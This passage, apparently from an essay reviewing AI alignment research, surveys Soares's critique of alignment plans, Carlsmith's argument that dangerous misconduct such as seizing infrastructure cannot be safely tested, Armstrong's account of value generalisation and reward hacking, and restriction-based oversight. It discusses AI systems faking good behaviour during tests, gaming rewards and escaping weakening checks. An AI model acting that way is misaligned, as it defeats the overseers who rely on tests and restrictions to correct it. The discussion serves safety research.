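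Other recent work offers more hope of fully understanding models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the AI company, announced that researchers could now understand most of the individual neurons in very large language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls this an important update but rejects the claim that it nearly solves interpretability, partly because the new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one of 1.7 per cent. If the result holds up, researchers could examine each new model faster, which would help oversight keep up. They would still need to know how the neurons work together in a setting nobody has examined.

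### Plans that go round the hard part

In a sequel to his essay on the sharp left turn, Soares asked whether various research plans would keep a system's goals in place once its abilities spread far beyond training. He argued that most either assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. He wrote the survey as conversations with imagined versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them.

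One plan was to make AI systems truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that truthfulness, like any other goal, would have to survive as the systems' abilities grew. He would consider it an enormous advance just to build a highly capable system that reliably pursued a much simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

Another plan would train a second system to report what the first one knows, and then use the reports to correct the first system. Soares objected that the first system's new abilities might not come from training. Its new concepts might also become unreadable to the second system. If the second system became capable enough to keep up, people would have to worry about its honesty instead.

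He gave a similar answer to the argument that a perfect reward would improve a system's skills and values together. He said this would be true only if all the improvement came from the training that used the reward.

Soares supported interpretability research but doubted that it would be enough. It would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the jump in abilities, in a system that people could direct toward a goal of their choosing. It would also have to give them a deep enough understanding to do so. He thought the field was attempting much less than that. The recent move toward nearer-term work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind fits his description, although both teams have good reasons for it.

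Soares made an exception for John Wentworth, who hoped to show that very different minds arrive at many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. He doubted the idea but thought it at least addressed the right problem.

The survey finds the same gap in plans that otherwise have little in common. But only readers who expect a system's abilities to grow quickly and outside the developer's control will see it as a gap. If those abilities grow mostly through training that people supervise, it is reasonable to train a system, watch for wrong goals and correct them. Soares accepts that alignment may be easy but doesn't think anyone should rely on that.

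### From harmless tests to dangerous choices

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the problem persists even without a sudden jump, because some kinds of misconduct are too dangerous to test for directly. A developer cannot safely find out whether a system would seize control of critical infrastructure by giving it a real opportunity. She has to train and test it where misconduct would do little harm, then trust it where misconduct would be catastrophic. If it fails there, she gets no second attempt. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". It applies to every method in the table because the same experiments are unsafe whichever method the developer uses.

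Greater ability makes the problem worse in two ways. First, a very capable system has dangerous options in more places, so fewer tests are safe. For example, a system that can break through most computer security is risky to run on most networks. Second, some of the situations the system will face do not exist yet, such as a world where someone has cured cancer, so nobody can yet observe how it would act in them.

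Carlsmith does not think this makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the Moon on the first try. A system only needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Researchers can run far more experiments on an AI system than psychologists can run on a person, and they can use other AI systems to help. He thinks people may soon have better grounds for trusting an AI system of roughly human ability than for trusting a human.

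Carlsmith breaks the task into steps. The developer gets the system to follow instructions wherever she can safely test it, makes sure that it isn't faking good behavior, and then has to show that it will also behave well in dangerous situations. She also needs instructions that rule out catastrophic actions, but Carlsmith expects these to be comparatively easy to write. He considers faking the hardest problem because a system that fakes well looks exactly like a safe one. If the system weren't faking, extending its good behavior to dangerous situations would resemble an ordinary scientific problem, since nothing would be trying to mislead researchers.

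Some recent evidence suggests that moving from tests to real use can improve behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the evaluation respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production. This is encouraging, but the warnings arose in everyday work, and a system could treat a chance to do something irreversible very differently. OpenAI says a central research question is how well such measurements extend to unfamiliar situations.

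### One kind of failure or many?

Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on inferring preferences, has argued that most alignment failures are failures to generalise values. People's values refer to things like humans, suffering and consent, which they understand well enough in ordinary life. When someone's picture of the world changes, these concepts may no longer have clear boundaries. For instance, it might be unclear whether a computer simulation of a person can suffer.

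Armstrong points out that science can sometimes drop a concept that stops working, as biology dropped the idea of a special life force. But nobody can drop "suffering" from the instruction to prevent suffering. Someone has to decide what the word covers in the new cases, and they cannot decide that by observation alone.

He describes reward hacking in the same way, as a measure that works in the setting where someone chose it and fails in the setting that optimisation creates. He also doubts that developers can avoid the difficulty by solving a simpler problem. If they build a system that relies on the uncoerced judgement of a well-informed person, somebody still has to decide which facts she needs and what counts as coercion. If her child were in danger and there were no time to explain, for example, she would want the system to put her under great pressure to act. If they instead make a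 system indifferent to whether people switch it off, it won't resist, but it also has no reason to look after the switch and might melt it down for some other purpose.

This account describes many failures well, but it is so general that it explains less than it seems to. Engineers could also describe most bridge collapses as assumptions that held in one place and failed in another. The account also doesn't cover every failure. The operator who approves of abandoning his friend has been deceived about the case he is judging, so that failure would remain even if the system never met a new situation.

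If Armstrong is right that there is one underlying problem, improving how a system generalises should reduce many apparently unrelated failures. OpenAI's training in beneficial traits did this to some extent, but the weak correlations between its safety tests suggest that many failures remain fairly separate.

### What could make the problems shrink

A good enough prior could help every method. If pretraining left a model strongly inclined towards what people actually want, that inclination would fill the gaps left by ratings, specifications and tests. Developers can already shape such inclinations with documents and stories. But the prior must favour what people want over what they would merely approve of, and it must survive later optimisation. The results of OpenAI's midtraining experiment and Kutasov and colleagues' work differ on how well it survives. The prior must also extend to concepts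 that the model learns afterwards, which hardly any experiment has tested.

Repeated correction could keep each shift small. Suppose a developer makes 20 changes to a model and its tools, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing serious misconduct. The chance that none of them does is about 67 per cent. If overseers catch and fix nine in ten of the problems before they do harm, it rises to 96 per cent. This improvement depends on overseers noticing problems early and on the problems being reversible, which mistakes in Carlsmith's dangerous situations are not.

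The changes also have to be small in the ways that matter. Moving the coin altered only a small part of the screen. Letting the wholesaler's assistant send its own messages might take one click, but then nobody checks a guessed amount before it reaches a customer.

Restricting what a system may do is the most dependable of these remedies, because a developer can confirm that a tool is disconnected without knowing anything about the model's values. The restriction removes some abilities from the overhang and makes others harder to reach. Armstrong, who worked on several restricted designs, found them more or less effective, but the systems could do very little.

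Eric Drexler, another researcher in Soares's survey, proposed dividing work among many narrow AI services so that no single system could pursue large plans of its own. Soares replied that such services would either be too weak to matter or include a system that poses the whole alignment problem. That may be true of the most ambitious projects, but it is too pessimistic about ordinary business, where an assistant that drafts payment reminders but cannot send them is still useful.

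The restriction has to last, though. Customers want systems that do more, and a developer who sells access to a model does not control most of the software that customers connect to it. Restrictions can also weaken without any change to the software. After reading 500 good drafts, the office manager may start approving the rest without reading them, and the assistant is then sending messages that nobody has checked.
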